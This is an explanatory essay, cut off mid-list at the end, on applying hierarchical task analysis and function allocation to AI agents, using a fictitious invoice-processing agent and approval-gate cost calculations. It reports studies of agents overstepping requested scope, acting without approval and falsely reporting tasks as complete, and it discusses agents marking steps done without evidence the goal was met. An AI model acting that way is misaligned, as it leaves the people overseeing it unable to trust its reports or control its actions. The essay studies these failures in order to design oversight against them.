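# Hierarchical Task Analysis and Function Allocation for AI Agent Work

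## Dividing a job between people and machines

Human factors is the study of how people work with equipment and how to design equipment, procedures and jobs to suit people. Two of its long-standing activities are task analysis and function allocation. In task analysis, an analyst breaks a piece of work into parts and examines what each part demands. In function allocation, a designer decides which parts people will do, which machines will do and which they will share. Engineers developed both for settings such as aircraft, petrochemical plants and nuclear control rooms. Companies now face the same decisions in ordinary offices because they have begun to hand clerical and professional work to AI agents.

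An *AI agent* is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. A *tool call* is one action that reads or changes something outside the agent, such as opening a file or sending an email. The model only proposes these actions. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a working agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that gives the model context, carries out the proposed actions and returns the results. Together they work on files, records and applications within the task's permissions, repeating the cycle until the work is complete or someone stops it.

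Instructions to an agent are usually short. Someone who tells an agent to fix a piece of code has not said which files it may alter, or whether it should ask before deleting one. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, observe that people who delegate in this way give the agent a good deal of discretion, because it interprets the request, picks the actions and decides how to report them. For most jobs, there is no good single answer to whether the agent may do the whole job alone, because the parts can differ greatly in how hard they are and in how much harm a mistake would do.

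### An agent that handles invoices

Suppose that a company receives 1,000 invoices a month from its suppliers and gives the handling of them to an AI agent. The company and all the figures about it are fictitious. The job has five parts:

1. Read the invoice.
2. Match it to a purchase order, the company's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price.
3. Settle mismatches with the supplier by email.
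4. Update supplier records, including bank details.
5. Schedule payment.

If the agent misreads an amount in part 1, the error will often show up in part 2, when the invoice does not match the order. If it enters the wrong bank account in part 4, no later step would catch the error, and the company may learn of it only when the supplier asks for its money. An email announcing new bank details may also come from a thief posing as the supplier. A manager who can only approve or refuse the agent for the whole job must either accept the risk of paying the wrong account or give up the agent's help with reading and matching, including 1,000 readings a month that it might do well.

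In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list eleven task characteristics that affect delegation, including reversibility. They count executing a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an external email as irreversible, and call for stricter limits on such acts than on drafting an email or flagging a database entry. By that standard, the five parts are still too coarse. In part 3, the agent could draft a reply to a supplier at very little risk, but sending it commits the company to whatever it contains.

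Tomašev and colleagues stress that delegation also involves assigning authority and responsibility, which splitting the job further would not settle. It helps to separate four questions: what the parts are, who can do each part, who may do each part, and who answers for the result. In practice people confuse them, most often by treating a demonstration that an agent can do something as a reason to let it.

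### What the parts are

A *function* is something that the whole system must accomplish, described without saying whether a person or a machine does it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) sets out how the agency's staff should review the human side of a plant's design. One of the functions it names is reactivity control, which means keeping the nuclear reaction within bounds. Control rods, automatic systems and operators may all contribute to that. In the invoice job, "the company pays only for what it ordered" describes a function, but "the clerk compares the invoice with the order" does not, because it specifies who does the comparing.

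A *task* is a group of activities with a common purpose. The NRC expects designers to allocate functions first, then work out what tasks the people's share involves, and then group those tasks into jobs. This order matters for anyone bringing in an agent, because an existing job description lists tasks shaped around a human worker. In part 4 of the invoice job, for example, updating supplier records makes sense as one task for a clerk who has the record open anyway. But changing a telephone number and changing a bank account serve different functions and carry very different risks, even if the agent makes both changes with the same tool call.

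An *operation* is the unit of hierarchical task analysis, a method that dates from 1967. Annett (2003), in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, specifies an operation by its goal, the input that activates the goal, the action that helps attain it and the feedback that shows it is attained. For part 2 of the invoice job, the goal might be that every line of the invoice corresponds to something on an order. The arrival of a readable invoice activates the goal, the action is to find the order and compare the two, and the feedback is that items, quantities and prices agree. The analyst can write this description before deciding whether a person or an agent will do the work, but has to state what counts as success, which the phrase "match the invoice" leaves vague.

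### Who can do them, and who may

*Function allocation* means deciding which functions a person performs, which a machine performs and which they share. The international ergonomics standard ISO 6385 has a similar definition, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Allocation of Functions*, of the process of deciding whether humans, equipment, hardware or software will implement a system's functions. Discussions of allocation usually start with what people and machines are able to do. For instance, the NRC's guidance is that a machine should probably perform any action needed within seconds of a pump failing, because operators are unlikely to notice the failure and act in time. According to a recent review of the field, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), any allocation depends on whether complete automation is mandatory, for safety or some other reason, and whether it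 is achievable. Complete automation is seldom both, so most work ends up divided between people and machines.

Neither of those questions covers whether anyone has permitted the machine to act. This omission does little harm in conventional automation. An engineer who connects a controller to a valve so that it can open the valve is both allocating the task and permitting it. But an agent with an email account and access to the supplier database can do many things that nobody allocated to it, and the person who set it up may not have thought of most of them.

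*Authority* is what an agent may do without asking, as distinct from what it is able to do. Tests can show an agent's ability, which changes whenever a better model comes out. Somebody entitled to do so decides the agent's authority, which stays the same until somebody revises it, even if the model improves. That decision should still take ability into account, since it would be foolish to authorise an agent to do what it does badly.

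Mittal and colleagues show the gap between ability and authority in ordinary use. They searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for cases in which an agent didn't behave as its user expected. They counted agents that went beyond the requested scope, took consequential actions without approval or falsely reported an action as complete, and they excluded cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task. Their classifier flagged 4,367 posts. That figure is a poor measure of how common such failures are, because people choose what to post, coding communities are heavily represented in the sample, and the classifier, which the researchers set to avoid false alarms, had an average recall of only 0.66 when checked against human labels. The posts are still good evidence that these failures occur even when the agent is capable of the task. Mittal and colleagues also cite research by Pochampally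 and others in which users regretted delegating after an agent overstepped its authorisation, even where the output counted as a success.

### Who answers for the result

One party can have permission to act while another is responsible for the outcome. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable digital identities, records permission and responsibility as separate relations. Ownership ties an agent to the human who is responsible for it, and delegation gives the agent a temporary right to act. In the proposal's example, a user named Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. Alice remains the owner after the permission expires, and she has to explain any trades that went badly.

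Xu and colleagues draw the line elsewhere. They write that an agent carries out delegated work on the requester's behalf and is itself accountable for the result. In their framework, this means checking the result against the request. That check is sensible, but it is a weak form of accountability, because a company cannot recover a misdirected payment from a language model, and a supplier still waiting for the money will want to speak to a person. In the invoice job, somebody in the company has to answer for each payment, whatever the agent is allowed to do alone.

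That arrangement creates extra work that the allocation itself doesn't show. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, studied what happens when one party has the authority to act and another is responsible for the outcome, a mismatch they credit David Woods with identifying in 1985. The responsible party then needs information about the work, has to monitor whoever is doing it, and may have to step in. The researchers simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport under one air traffic controller, and combined five ways of dividing authority between crews and controller with five ways of dividing responsibility. Across the 25 combinations, the total load on each party depended more on who was responsible than on who acted. This is partly because the program generated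 a monitoring action for every mismatch and assumed that everyone worked instantly and without error. The simulation is best read as a count of the checking that an allocation implies, since it didn't test whether real people would do that checking or do it well.

For the invoice job, the same count gives up to 3,000 pieces of work a month from reading, matching and scheduling payment alone. A clerk who answers for everything the agent does must either check each one or take it on trust. In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett (2014) require that each party be able to perform each of its functions and all of them together, including the work of coordinating with the others. A clerk who could check any one of the 3,000 items may well be unable to check them all. Serious errors also may not stand out. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of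 agents about concrete failures, the failures that the users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

### From motion study to task analysis

Analysts were breaking work into parts well before these questions about machines arose. Diaper (2006), in *Task Analysis at the Heart of Human-Computer Interaction*, traces the practice to publications by Frank Gilbreth in 1911 and Frederick Taylor in 1912. Both men sought the most efficient way to do a given piece of work. *Worker at a Fixed Workplace* (2016) describes how Frank and Lillian Gilbreth filmed people at work, studied the film frame by frame and broke the movements into basic elements, which they called therbligs (roughly "Gilbreth" backwards). Such studies led to rules of economical movement, for example that both hands should begin and finish a motion together.

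Time-and-motion study of this kind suits repetitive manual work, because when the surroundings and purpose stay constant, the actions vary little and a list of them is a fair description of the work. Annett recounts that during the 1950s, automation reduced the physical effort in many industrial and military jobs and increased the mental effort of monitoring and controlling complicated machinery. Two operators might then reach the same goal in different ways. A record of their hand movements would miss most of what they were doing, and a list of their actions could mislead anyone who didn't know what the actions were for.

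The psychologist Robert B. Miller gave an early response in *A Method For Man-machine Task Analysis* (1953), a report for the US Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory. He treated the operator as one of the links between a system's inputs and its outputs. The analyst starts from the standards of quality and quantity that the whole system must meet and breaks these into variables or functions. The analyst then identifies what the operator must be able to tell apart on each display and what response the operator must make with each control. The method also covers behaviour that a film would not record: decisions, memory, anticipation, coordination with others, judging whether one's own response was adequate, and typical errors. It separates procedural tasks, which have distinct steps, from continuous ones such as tracking a target.

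One can overstate the contrast with the Gilbreths, since *Perspectives on Cognitive Task Analysis*, a history of the field, argues that task analysis has dealt with mental work from the beginning. Still, Miller's method, which explicitly covers decisions and characteristic errors, is much closer to what the invoice job needs, because little of the important work in that job is manual. He designed it for specialists planning training and training equipment, so it takes the operator's job as given and is used to identify what a person must learn to do it. This limits its use here, because it does not address whether a person should have that job at all. A report edited by Paul Fitts had raised that question two years earlier, with a list comparing the abilities of people and machines.

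Later methods roughly follow the four questions. Hierarchical task analysis produces the parts, and the analyst multiplies the probability of a failure by its cost to decide when to stop dividing and to get a first idea of how closely to supervise. Keystroke-level models break computer work down much further, into single key presses and pointer movements, so they are relevant to agents that operate a screen as a person would. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, describes tasks across the whole economy, and researchers use it to estimate how much of each occupation AI could speed up or take over. Fitts lists compare human and machine abilities in general terms. Structured allocation procedures add cost, workload and a documented reason for each choice, and dynamic allocation lets the division change while the work is under way. Interdependence analysis examines what each party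 needs to see, know or get from the other to do its share. In system-theoretic process analysis, a safety method, the analyst looks for commands that would cause harm if given, withheld or mistimed, and uses them to derive limits on what an agent may do. Those limits then have to be turned into permissions, such as whether the invoice agent can change a bank account number without a person's approval.

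## Hierarchical task analysis and its goals, operations and plans

John Annett and K. D. Duncan published hierarchical task analysis in 1967. It was first used to train people to control plant in the steel and petrochemical industries. The analyst starts with the goal of a job, divides it into subgoals, and stops when more detail would serve no purpose. Annett distinguishes analyzing a task from merely describing it, because an analysis is meant to find where performance fails, or could fail, and to propose a remedy.

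Part of the reasoning comes from a 1951 paper by Alphonse Chapanis on errors in systems of people and machines. If the errors of the components are uncorrelated, the variance of the whole system's error is the sum of their variances:

σ²(total) = σ²(1) + σ²(2) + σ²(3) + …

Each component's error is squared before being added to the others, so the largest source affects the total disproportionately. Suppose the invoice company's payment dates vary with a standard deviation of 3 days because of mismatches and 1 day because of slow reading. The combined standard deviation is √(9 + 1), or about 3.2 days. Eliminating the reading delay would reduce it only to 3.0, but halving the mismatch delay would reduce it to about 1.8. It therefore makes sense to divide the branches of a job that cause the most error into finer steps and leave the others as they are. This calculation assumes that the errors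 are uncorrelated, which is doubtful for an AI agent because a single model does both the reading and the matching and could misunderstand the same thing in both.

### Goals and operations

A goal in this method is a state of affairs that someone could check. It is either active, meaning someone is pursuing it, or latent, meaning certain conditions would make it active. For example, getting a supplier's new bank details right is a latent goal for most of the month.

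The operation, with its input, action and feedback, derives from a unit that George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed in 1960. In their example, a person hammering a nail tests whether it is flush with the wood, hammers it if it isn't, tests again, and stops once it is flush. They called this a TOTE unit, for Test, Operate, Test, Exit. The first test corresponds to an operation's input, the hammering to its action and the second test to its feedback. TOTE units can contain other TOTE units, as hammering contains lifting and striking, and this nesting gives the method its hierarchy.

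Annett thinks analysts commonly underestimate problems with feedback, perhaps because they write "do x" where they should write "achieve state x". Writing "do x" makes it easy to assume that doing x is enough. Delayed feedback makes the problem worse. An operator who lowers the temperature of a vessel may have to wait for a laboratory test to learn how this affected the product, and an agent that emails a supplier may wait days for an answer.

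### Redescription and plans

*Redescription* replaces an operation with the suboperations that make it up. A goal may need redescription because it has several criteria, such as paying the right amount and paying on time, or because reaching it takes several stages. The University of Bologna's *Hierarchical Task Analysis flowchart*, taken from a 2013 handbook by Stanton, Salmon and Rafferty, presents the procedure as a loop. The analyst states the overall goal, the subordinate operations and the plan, checks whether the redescription is adequate, and revises it if not. The analyst then checks whether each suboperation needs redescribing too. To decide when to stop, the analyst usually weighs how likely a failure is and how serious its consequences would be.

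Suboperations have to be mutually exclusive, so that no two overlap, and exhaustive, so that attaining all the subgoals attains the goal above them. Checking for both catches mistakes, as the invoice job will show.

A *plan* is the rule for when and in what order to carry out the suboperations. Annett describes three main types. In a fixed sequence, each suboperation starts when the previous one has attained its goal, and people tend to forget steps if the sequence is long or unfamiliar. A selective rule has the form "if x, do this; if y, do that", and people may pick the wrong rule or apply the right rule to the wrong object. A time-sharing plan requires two or more operations at once, which can lead to distraction and overload. Annett and his colleagues used a compact notation for the plans of a warship's anti-submarine team, in which > marks a sequence, / marks a choice, + marks parallel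 work, and : marks a set of operations whose timing and order don't matter. The team's plan for identifying threats is 1+2, because its members must scan for new contacts while they classify the ones they have.

The whole job is numbered 0, its suboperations are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the suboperations of 2 are 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. The numbers follow the order in which the analyst wrote the operations down, and only the plan gives the order for doing them.

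Andrew Shepherd's analysis of a supermarket checkout, which Annett reproduces, shows how operations and plans fit together. Operation 0 has five suboperations, and Plan 0 sets when each is done. The cashier sets up the till at the start of the shift, deals with purchases when a customer arrives, completes the till operations at the end of the shift, cleans the conveyor after a spillage, and refers to the supervisor when there is a problem the cashier can't deal with. Three levels down, operation 2.5.3, "enter price", has a selective plan that depends on whether the goods are loose or the bar code is missing or fails to read. A notes column records what to do about weak points, such as giving some cashiers more training to spot forged notes and coins. Beside "refer to supervisor", Shepherd notes that supervisors are not always at their desks. The same problem may arise when an agent is told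 to ask a person when in doubt.

The printed version also contains an error. Plan 2, which covers dealing with a customer, tells the cashier to go to suboperation 6 "if there is a spillage", but suboperation 6 is obtaining payment. Read literally, the plan has the cashier take payment only when there is a spillage. A cashier would correct this without noticing. Software can't be relied on to do the same, so someone needs to trace every branch of a plan written for it.

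### The seven steps

Annett sets out the procedure in seven steps:

1. Decide the purpose of the analysis.
2. Get the stakeholders to agree on the goals of the task and how to measure them.
3. Choose sources of information.
4. Gather the information and draft the table or diagram.
5. Check the draft with the stakeholders.
6. Pick out the operations that matter for the purpose.
7. Form hypotheses about what causes failures and, if possible, test them.

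In the second step, the analyst asks what objective evidence would show that a goal has been attained and what would happen if it weren't. The first answer supplies the feedback for each operation, and the second shows how serious a failure would be.

For the third, he recommends several independent sources, because even skilled people may not know how they do their work. In one case he observed, operators could not say which cues they used for an important decision. An experiment that blocked off sources of information one by one showed that they were going by the sound of the machinery, not the look of the product, as might have been expected. Written procedures have gaps too. *Protocols versus practice*, a study of how community pharmacists in England check prescriptions, built its first hierarchy from eight written procedures, with six main subtasks, 28 lower ones and eight plans, and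 then took it to a panel of five expert pharmacists for refinement. *Performance Analysis Technique*, by Ashraf, Jei and colleagues, combines hierarchical task analysis with a second method to study the difference between "work as imagined" in procedures and "work as done" in industries such as oil and gas. A company that gives an agent its procedures manual is giving it the work as imagined, which probably leaves out what the clerk has learned about particular suppliers.

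The fifth step matters because people often remember exceptions only when they see a draft. In the invoice job, a warehouse manager might ask where anyone checks that the goods arrived. The company would then have to decide whether that check is part of this job or the warehouse's.

### The invoice job, two levels down

The table below redescribes the five parts of the invoice job. Each goal is worded as a state of affairs that either a person or an agent could bring about. "Refer" means passing the case to whoever is accountable for the payment.

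| Operation and goal | Suboperations | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Every valid invoice has a payment scheduled for the right amount, account and date | 1 to 5 below | When an invoice arrives, 1 > 2. If it differs from the order, 3, then 2 again. When they agree, 5. When a supplier reports new details, 4. While a change of bank details is open, hold 5 for that supplier. |
| 1. The invoice data are complete and correct | 1.1 It is clear whether the document is a new invoice. 1.2 Supplier, order number, lines and total are on file. 1.3 The lines add up to the total. | 1.1; if it is new, 1.2 > 1.3. If the lines don't add up, repeat 1.2 once, then refer. |
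| 2. Every difference between invoice and order is on file | 2.1 The right order is open. 2.2 Differences in items and quantities are on file. 2.3 Differences in price are on file. | 2.1, then 2.2 : 2.3. If there is no order, refer. |
| 3. Company and supplier agree on the correction | 3.1 The cause of the mismatch is clear. 3.2 The supplier has a proposal. 3.3 The supplier has answered. 3.4 The corrected invoice, credit note or amended order is on file. | 3.1 > 3.2 > 3.3. If the supplier accepts, 3.4. If not, repeat from 3.1. If no answer comes within five working days, repeat 3.2. After a second refusal or silence, refer. |
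| 4. The supplier's record is correct | 4.1 A known contact has confirmed the change by telephone, on a number held before the request. 4.2 Contact details are current. 4.3 Bank details are current. | For a postal address, 4.2. For a telephone number, 4.1 > 4.2. For a bank account, 4.1 > 4.3. If nobody can confirm, refer. |
| 5. The bank holds a correct payment order | 5.1 The amount matches the agreed invoice. 5.2 The account matches the supplier's record. 5.3 The date meets the payment terms. 5.4 The bank has accepted the order. | 5.1 : 5.2 : 5.3, then 5.4. |

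Writing this out changes the job in several places. A careful comparison can succeed and still find invoice lines that match nothing on an order, so the goal suggested earlier for part 2, that every line correspond to something on an order, is wrong. It would reward an agent for reporting a match whether or not there was one.

Suboperations should be exclusive, but two of these overlap. Invoices usually have bank details printed on them, so an agent could take the account number from the invoice in operation 1 or from the supplier's record in operation 4. If either source is allowed, a forged invoice can redirect a payment without anyone changing the record, so suboperation 5.2 uses only the record. Suboperations should also be exhaustive, but none of the five confirms that the supplier received the money. Operation 0 ends once the payment is scheduled, though the company could add a sixth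 operation to confirm receipt.

The second rule in Plan 4 follows Annett's advice to ask what might happen as well as what should happen. A thief who knows that the company confirms new bank details by telephone could first request a harmless-looking change of telephone number, wait a week, and then submit new bank details and answer the confirmation call. Treating the two changes as unrelated items on a list would miss this.

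The hierarchy ends in 17 *leaf operations*, which the analyst has chosen not to redescribe further. They are natural points at which to decide who does what. *Neonatal nasogastric tube feeding in a low-resource African setting* did this for people, in a study of nurses in Kenya feeding sick newborns through nasal tubes. Three researchers redescribed the procedure, then marked each leaf operation with how far nurses shared it with others and under what supervision.

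### What the feedback column shows

For an agent, much of the method's value comes from analysing the feedback of each operation. A tool call nearly always returns something, usually evidence that the action took place.

| Operation | Evidence of the action | Evidence of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Invoice data | The software extracted text from the file | The lines add up to the total, and the order number exists |
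| 3. Agreed correction | "Email sent" | A credit note or corrected invoice arrives, and a second comparison finds no difference |
| 4.3 Bank details | "Record saved" | The supplier's known contact reads back the same account number |
| 5.4 Payment order | "Order accepted" | The bank's list of pending payments shows the right amount, account and date |

When an agent records "email sent", the entry is true, but the mismatch is still unsettled. In TOTE terms, the agent has operated and exited without the second test. This failure differs from the false reports of completion that Mittal and colleagues counted, and it may be harder to catch because every entry in the agent's log is accurate. The goal of operation 3 has to stay active until the supplier answers, which may be well after the agent's session ends. Something outside the agent, even just a dated entry in a queue, has to bring the case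 back.

Most of the evidence in the last column also comes from a source other than the agent. For example, a credit note has to come from the supplier, however confident the agent is that one is on its way. If the agent's own statement is the only evidence available for an operation, nobody can really check that operation.

### How well people apply the method

The method is harder to apply than it looks. Annett reports a survey by Ainsworth and Marshall of 30 task analyses from the defence industry. Only half specified a stopping rule, a third had no diagram, and only a minority reported recommendations and explained how they followed from the analysis. *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies* (Huddlestone and Stanton, 2016) reports that Ainsworth and Marshall also covered the nuclear industry, for about 90 studies in all. Most of the nuclear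 hierarchical analyses included plans, but only a minority of the military ones did. Readers unfamiliar with the method said they sometimes misread the results. The surveys don't show why the defence analyses were less complete, but an invoice hierarchy without plans would lose nearly everything of interest in the table above.

Beginners find the method slow. In a study by Stanton and Stevenage, nine engineering students had up to four hours of training and practice in 11 methods and a week later used each of them to evaluate a car radio. Hierarchical task analysis took the longest, both in measured time and in the students' judgement. Patrick, Gregov and Halliday taught a small group of students the main features of the method and asked them to analyse making a cup of tea or painting a door. The students did poorly when scored on 13 criteria, above all at building an adequate hierarchy.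 Many produced something closer to a flowchart, and most did not formally specify plans, though Huddlestone and Stanton note that the students may just have forgotten to. Better training in a second study improved the analyses, but problems remained.

In *Skill components of task analysis*, Adams, Fisk and Rogers gave the same six cooking and communication tasks to 36 novices and eight experienced analysts. With training, the novices improved on some criteria but stayed well short of full marks on others. The experienced analysts also scored low on some criteria, though their scores may understate their skill. They had to work from a brief description and their own knowledge, without the interviews and observation they would normally rely on, and they may have had a different purpose in mind. The related *Guidelines for Training Functional Task Analysis*, by Adams, Rogers and Fisk, reports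 that novices rarely stated without prompting how anyone would know that a subgoal had been met, which is the column that matters most when delegating to an agent. Some still didn't state it after instruction.

In *What price ergonomics?*, Stanton and Young trained eight people in a range of methods and compared their predictions with what 30 people did when using a radio-cassette machine. On a scale where 1 would be perfect, hierarchical task analysis scored only 0.226 for reliability (how consistent the results are) and 0.188 for validity (how close they come to what happened). The keystroke-level model, which predicts how long a practised user will take, scored 0.916 and 0.769.

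The validity figure deserves some scepticism because the article doesn't explain what counted as a correct prediction for hierarchical task analysis, which predicts little by itself. An earlier survey by Stanton and Young, *Is Utility in the Mind of the Beholder?*, described it as little more than a task description that other methods take as input. The low reliability is harder to dismiss, because descriptions of the same task ought to resemble each other. Eight analysts and one car-stereo-sized device make a small study, but there is little other evidence. None of the 18 ergonomists who answered the earlier survey could point to documented evidence that their methods were reliable or valid, and Baber and Young (2021), in *Making ergonomics accountable*, still saw much for the profession to do.

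Annett writes that the real test of an analysis is whether the remedies based on it work, and acknowledges that researchers rarely if ever report such results. He offers the method's continued use over 30 years as perhaps the best evidence of its value. *Research on Task Complexity Measurements in Human—Computer Interaction*, a 2025 study of emergency procedures in a nuclear plant, still uses it. But people can keep using a method because they learned it in training, or because another method requires its output, so its long use is weak evidence that it gives right answers.

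The company can do better than that for its own hierarchy with modest effort. Two people could analyse the job separately and compare results, treating each disagreement as a place where the job is unclear. They could then try to trace each of last month's 1,000 invoices through the plans. Any invoice they couldn't trace would reveal a case they had missed, before an agent had to improvise.

### An agent's own to-do list

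Many agents already break a long job into a to-do list at the start, then tick off items as they go. For an invoice with a price difference, the list might be to read the invoice, find the order, email the supplier about the price, and schedule payment. The list looks like the first level of a hierarchy, and for a one-off job that nobody will analyse, it is much better than nothing. The agent can also revise it halfway through, unlike a printed diagram.

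As an analysis, though, the list has roughly the same faults as the students' work. Its items name actions rather than goals. Its only plan is to go from top to bottom, and it includes nothing about what to do if the supplier refuses or never answers. The agent ticks the third item as soon as it sends the email. The list covers only the current invoice, but the hierarchy has to cover any invoice that might arrive, including a forged one. Nobody else has agreed to the list, and an agent can't settle what it is authorised to do by writing its own list, however sensible.

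A company could combine the two by putting the hierarchy in the agent's instructions, letting the agent write its own list for each invoice, and counting an item as done only when it has the evidence for that operation's goal. Wingren, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Using role-play and Hierarchical Task Analysis for designing human-robot interaction*, took a similar approach to a robot that advises pharmacy customers about emergency contraception. They filmed two pharmacists serving people who played customers, analysed the recordings, and turned each goal and subgoal into a state of the robot's program, such as "greet", which leads to "identify need". The hierarchy also helped them find the points where a pharmacist should take over. They think the approach extends to language models, but they complain that plans become cluttered when several parties act in parallel and each step depends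 on what another party did before. A dispute with a supplier fits that description, so its plan could become cluttered too.

### Analyses written by language models

If people find the method slow and do it inconsistently, a language model might do it for them. Direct tests of this seem to be scarce. The closest is *From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025), which tested Claude Opus 4.1 on human reliability assessment, a related kind of analysis that estimates how likely operators are to fail. The model generated accident scenarios in which a tube ruptures in a nuclear plant's steam generator, then wrote a full assessment by an established method. Two experts in that method reviewed the assessment independently. The model showed substantial knowledge of the domain, and its scenarios were technically coherent, with suitable detail on procedures. It also produced a structured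 analysis of the mental work involved and the factors that affect performance. These results are encouraging for using a model to write the first draft of a hierarchy, but they don't show whether the draft would be exhaustive, since a coherent account of a task can still leave out a branch.

Other work is at an earlier stage. The UROP Symposium's *AI task assistance in Human Factors Engineering* describes a plan to have human-factors engineers rate AI-written work for accuracy, completeness and usability. Other researchers have language models write hierarchical task networks, which automated planning software uses to break goals into steps, as in *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025).

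Consistency is also a problem. The SAIHFER Lab's *Gen AI Human Factors Workflow Model* warns that the same prompts in a new chat session can produce different responses. Among human analysts, that variation would count as poor reliability, but with a model it is easy to use. A company could ask for ten hierarchies of the invoice job in ten fresh sessions and look at where they differ. Agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement between two people, because ten runs of one model share its blind spots. The model also has no access to what the clerk knows about suppliers unless somebody asks the clerk.

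### Whose goals, and for how long

All of this depends on the second of the seven steps, agreeing on the task's goals. Annett warns that designers, supervisors and operators can have subtly different goals for the same task. An analyst may help them resolve the differences but shouldn't impose a solution. If they can't say what objective evidence would show success, he thinks the validity of the whole analysis is in question.

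In the invoice job, the disagreement would probably appear in operation 3. Suppose an invoice is $4 too high. A buyer who depends on the supplier would rather pay than argue, an accountant may want the $4 back on principle, and a finance director may not mind a dispute that delays payment until next month. They could read the same email exchange and disagree about whether it settled the mismatch. A clerk who has worked with all three knows roughly when to let $4 go. If the company hasn't decided how an agent should handle such cases, the wording of the prompt or the model's default behavior will determine what it does.

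Goals also change during the work. The method can handle changes that the analyst foresaw, since a latent goal can become active when its condition arises. It cannot represent a goal that nobody thought of, such as keeping a failing supplier in business by paying early. *Perceptual control and feedback control in the analysis of complex tasks* describes dynamic tasks as a challenge for task analysis generally, and proposes combining the hierarchy with a theory of how people control what they perceive. The invoice company would benefit from a simpler measure, naming someone who can change the goals and who reviews the plans after each change. If the company decides to pay small suppliers within a week, suboperation 5.3 needs a new test of what counts as on time.

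## The probability-times-cost rule and how closely to supervise an agent

An analyst could go on redescribing operations indefinitely, so the method needs a stopping rule. Annett's ultimate rule is that the analyst stops once the analysis supplies all the information its purpose requires. This is hard to dispute but also hard to apply. In 1967, he and Duncan had proposed a more definite test, in which the analyst multiplies the probability p that an operation fails by the cost c of the failure and stops when the product is acceptably low.

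Suppose the invoice agent misreads 2% of invoices and each misreading costs $5 to correct, because the comparison with the purchase order usually exposes it. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5, or $0.10 per invoice. If 0.5% of the agent's changes to bank details are also wrong, and each wrong change costs $20,000, the expected loss is $100 per change. An analyst following the p × c rule would therefore examine changes to bank details more closely and not examine invoice reading further, even though misreadings are four times as likely.

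### How far to divide a task

The p × c rule saves work by limiting detailed analysis to the parts of a task that need it. A briefing note from HPOG, a human-performance group for the oil and gas industry, similarly advises keeping task analysis for safety-critical tasks and tasks that clearly need improving, because it takes time and usually specialist help.

An alternative is to take every branch down to the same depth. Peter Hornsby (2010), writing for interface designers, advises defining a clear stopping point in advance, and a set number of levels is the easiest one to define. It requires no estimates and makes hierarchies easier to compare, which is useful because analysts differ so much. But a fixed depth spreads effort evenly over parts with very uneven risk. If the company split each of its 17 leaf operations into four, it would have 68, and most of the new detail would concern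 mistakes that cost a few dollars. It could keep much of the benefit of a fixed rule by agreeing in advance on an acceptably low value for probability times cost, say $1 per case, and letting the depth vary.

Chapanis's argument that the largest source of error dominates the total is the reason for varying the depth. But variance gives more weight to a rare, large loss than expected loss (p × c) does. If an error costs c with probability p and nothing otherwise, the variance of the loss is p(1 − p)c², which is about 0.5 for a misreading and about 2 million for a change of bank details. The change of bank details has 1,000 times the expected loss of a misreading, but about 4 million times the variance. An analyst who uses p × c will therefore have trouble later with catastrophic losses.

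The estimate of p also depends on who does the work. Annett notes that an analysis may need much more detail to train complete novices than when experienced operators will do the task. A company that replaces the model behind its agent has in effect changed the operator and needs to estimate p again.

### When an approval gate pays

Annett and Duncan devised the rule for deciding how far to analyse a task. Using it to decide how closely to supervise an agent is an extension, and it requires two more quantities. An *approval gate* is a point at which the agent must wait for a person to agree before it acts. Let d be the share of errors that the reviewer catches and r the cost of one review. Without a gate, the expected loss on each action is p·c. With one, the company pays r every time and still loses c whenever an error gets past the reviewer, so the expected cost is r + p·c·(1 − d). The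 gate is worth having when

p·c·d > r

Suppose that a review costs $4 and catches 80% of errors.

| | Misreading an invoice | Wrong change of bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, p·c | $0.10 | $100 |
| Loss the gate prevents, p·c·d | $0.08 | $80 |
| Cost of a review, r | $4 | $4 |
| Worth a gate? | No | Yes |
| Smallest d at which a gate breaks even | None | 0.04 |
| Smallest p at which a gate breaks even | 1 | 0.00025 |

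Approving all 1,000 readings a month would cost $4,000 and prevent $80 of losses, so the company should gate only the bank details.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) takes a related approach to scheduling confirmations, using a model that weighs the agent's accuracy against the time a user spends confirming, diagnosing an error, correcting it and having the agent redo the work. Participants in its formative study were content with fewer confirmations when accuracy was high. Measuring the harm from errors in time works for everyday tasks on a screen, where a mistake mostly means redoing something, but much less well for harms such as a stolen payment.

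A gate can satisfy the inequality and still leave the operation too dangerous, because the inequality only compares having a gate with having none. Even at d = 0.8, each change of bank details has an expected loss of $20. The company therefore has to apply the original p × c rule again, to the errors that the reviewer misses.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The 0.8 is the most doubtful number in the table, and approval rates don't measure it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic thinks such a high approval rate suggests that many people click reflexively. It may be right, but the rate alone doesn't show this, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of the invoice agent's changes to bank details. Measuring d requires a test in which someone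 knows which requests are bad.

Anthropic ran one with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the text of a single permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the test recorded whether the person approved it. Three smaller studies used different tasks:

- Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. In one of the three conditions, 34 people had to approve or deny every action.
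- Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, using four designs of approval prompt.
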